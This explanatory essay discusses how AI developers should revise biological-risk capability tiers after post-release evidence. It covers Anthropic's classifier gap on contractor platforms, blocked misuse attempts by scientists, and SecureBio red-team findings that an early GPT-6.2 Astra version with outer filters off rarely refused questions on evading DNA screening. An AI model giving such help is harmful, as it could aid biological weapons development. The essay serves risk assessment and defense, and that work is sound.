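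The proposal is still worth trying if the actions at each level are modest. Weak evidence is enough to justify an outside assessment, because an unnecessary one wastes some money and a few weeks. Blocking most biology research for millions of users needs better evidence, and a developer could reserve that step for the higher levels.

### A gap in the safeguards

Developers also learn about danger after they release a model. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a failure in the company's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

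Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it still raised its February estimate of the risk from non-novel weapons from "very low" to "low", because finding one gap made it more likely that there were others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

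The change was reasonable even though nobody seems to have been hurt. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's safeguards have many hidden gaps. The company has a 50% chance of discovering a gap this year if there are many, and a 5% chance if there aren't. Discovering one raises the analyst's probability of many gaps from 10% to about 53%.

The lack of misuse is only partly reassuring. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 50,000 people puts the upper limit on the rate of attempted misuse at about 1 in 17,000, assuming the search would have found every case. At that rate, about 600 of 10 million ordinary users would try to misuse the models. The search could also have missed requests that looked like normal research, and contractors may not resemble the public.

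The gap changed how much the safeguards reduced the risk, but not what the models could do, so it was not a reason to move the models to a higher capability tier. A developer that judges capabilities and safeguards separately can raise its risk estimate immediately, without first arguing about the tier.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so. He thinks the trust should request one for at least the next report. A developer that has just discovered a gap it missed for eleven months has an especially good reason to seek an outside review.

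### Blocked attempts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. WDBO, a radio station, mentions a request for help making a virus more harmful.

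Such cases are evidence that some people with scientific skills seek this kind of help, although the phrase "could support" does not establish that they wanted to build a weapon. This matters for the choice of tier because, if most serious attempts come from trained scientists, a tier about beginners will miss much of the danger no matter how well a developer tests for it.

The cases don't show how often people try, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and can't count attempts it never detected. Nine blocked attempts would probably mean one missed attempt if Anthropic catches 90% of attempts, about nine if it catches half, and about 21 if it catches 30%.

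The only misuse of its Fable or Mythos models that Anthropic found in these cases was one attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. Strong safeguards, limited access to Mythos, or the short time since Fable 5's release in June could explain why it found so little. This is weak evidence about whether the models would be dangerous without their safeguards.

### What quiet years can show

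Suppose one analyst believes the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and another believes it is 5%. Two years pass without an attack. The chance of this is 0.99², or 98.0%, if the first analyst is right and 0.95², or 90.3%, if the second is. The likelihood ratio is 98.0/90.3, or about 1.09, so the two years without an attack only slightly favour the lower estimate.

Someone who began with equal confidence in both estimates should now put the probability of the lower one at 52%. It would take about 56 years without an attack for the lower estimate to become ten times as likely as the higher one. A single year with an attack would multiply the odds of the higher estimate by five, cancelling out about 39 years without one. A developer should therefore be much quicker to raise its estimate after an attack than to lower it after a period without one.

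Safeguards make years without an attack even less informative. Suppose the risk would be 5% without safeguards, but they prevent four-fifths of attacks and reduce it to 1%. In another world, the risk is 1% and the safeguards do nothing. The expected number of attacks is the same in both worlds, so waiting cannot distinguish them. Removing the safeguards would multiply the risk by five in the first world and leave it unchanged in the second.

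Near misses can provide much more information because they happen more often. Suppose the first analyst's view implies one serious failed attempt per year and the second's implies five. If attempts occur independently and investigators detect all of them, two years without one would favour the lower estimate by a factor of about 3,000 (e⁸). If investigators detect only 10%, the factor falls to 2.2. A developer that wants to learn from an absence of near misses needs to know what share of them investigators would have detected.

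### Rules for changing a tier

The response to an event should depend on what the event is evidence of. The rules below are one way to set this out in advance:

| Event | First response | Effect on the model's tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators find that a model materially helped an attack | Apply the higher tier's safeguards and retest the model | Treat the tier as reached until the tests rule it out |
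| A model gives dangerous help that its tests suggested it couldn't, even if nobody is harmed | Retest the relevant stage | The same, if the help is central to the tier's definition |
| A safeguard fails, with or without misuse | Repair it, look for similar failures and raise the risk estimate | None |
| The developer blocks an attempt | Update estimates of who tries and how often | None, but check whether the tier covers the right people |
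| Researchers find a new capability | Reassess the model by a fixed date | Depends on the result |
| Nothing happens | Keep testing | None |

The first rule doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, so it also covers failed attacks, which developers often wouldn't have to report under the state laws.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the third rule. An early version of the model, tested with the outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading screening for dangerous genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. No user was exposed to the weakness, but a developer should still ask why its own checks hadn't caught it, because the outer filters may also fail. The finding wasn't a reason to move the model from High to Critical.

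New research may be such a reason. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reports that its models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, though specialised models helped supply the sequences and select candidates. The ability is useful for medicine, and the results don't show that the models can design a weapon. But OpenAI's Critical level covers help with novel threats, so the company should check whether its tier evaluations captured this ability.

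Lowering a tier should require evidence that the model is less capable than the developer thought. A large trial or the discovery of a serious error in a test could provide it. Small errors usually won't be enough. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one of SecureBio's biology tests fell only from 61.6% to 59.2% when OpenAI corrected it for the model's use of web search. Better screening by DNA companies may justify lighter safeguards because the same capability now creates less risk, but the model should stay in its tier in case the screening later fails.

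A developer can often reduce the burden of a tier's safeguards without moving the model to a lower tier. Anthropic did this when it narrowed Fable 5's filter to let through more ordinary health questions. If the developer relaxes safeguards gradually and monitors the newly permitted requests, it can reverse the change if problems appear. It can't do this after publishing the model's weights, so the decision to publish them needs stronger evidence.

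Sometimes a tier's definition is wrong. Blocked attempts may come mainly from people it doesn't cover, or an attacker may get past the step everyone believed was the bottleneck. The developer should then rewrite the definition, but first publish its decision about each current model under the old wording. It should also explain how the new wording would change those decisions, and have an outsider check both. Models that meet the old definition should keep the old safeguards until the outsider has finished.

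Realised harm can also show that a tier's severity figure is too low, for instance if an attack that analysts expected to kill hundreds kills tens of thousands. A low death toll alone is not a good reason to reduce the figure, because an attack that kills five people may have failed through luck or a quick response, as the record of past attacks suggests.
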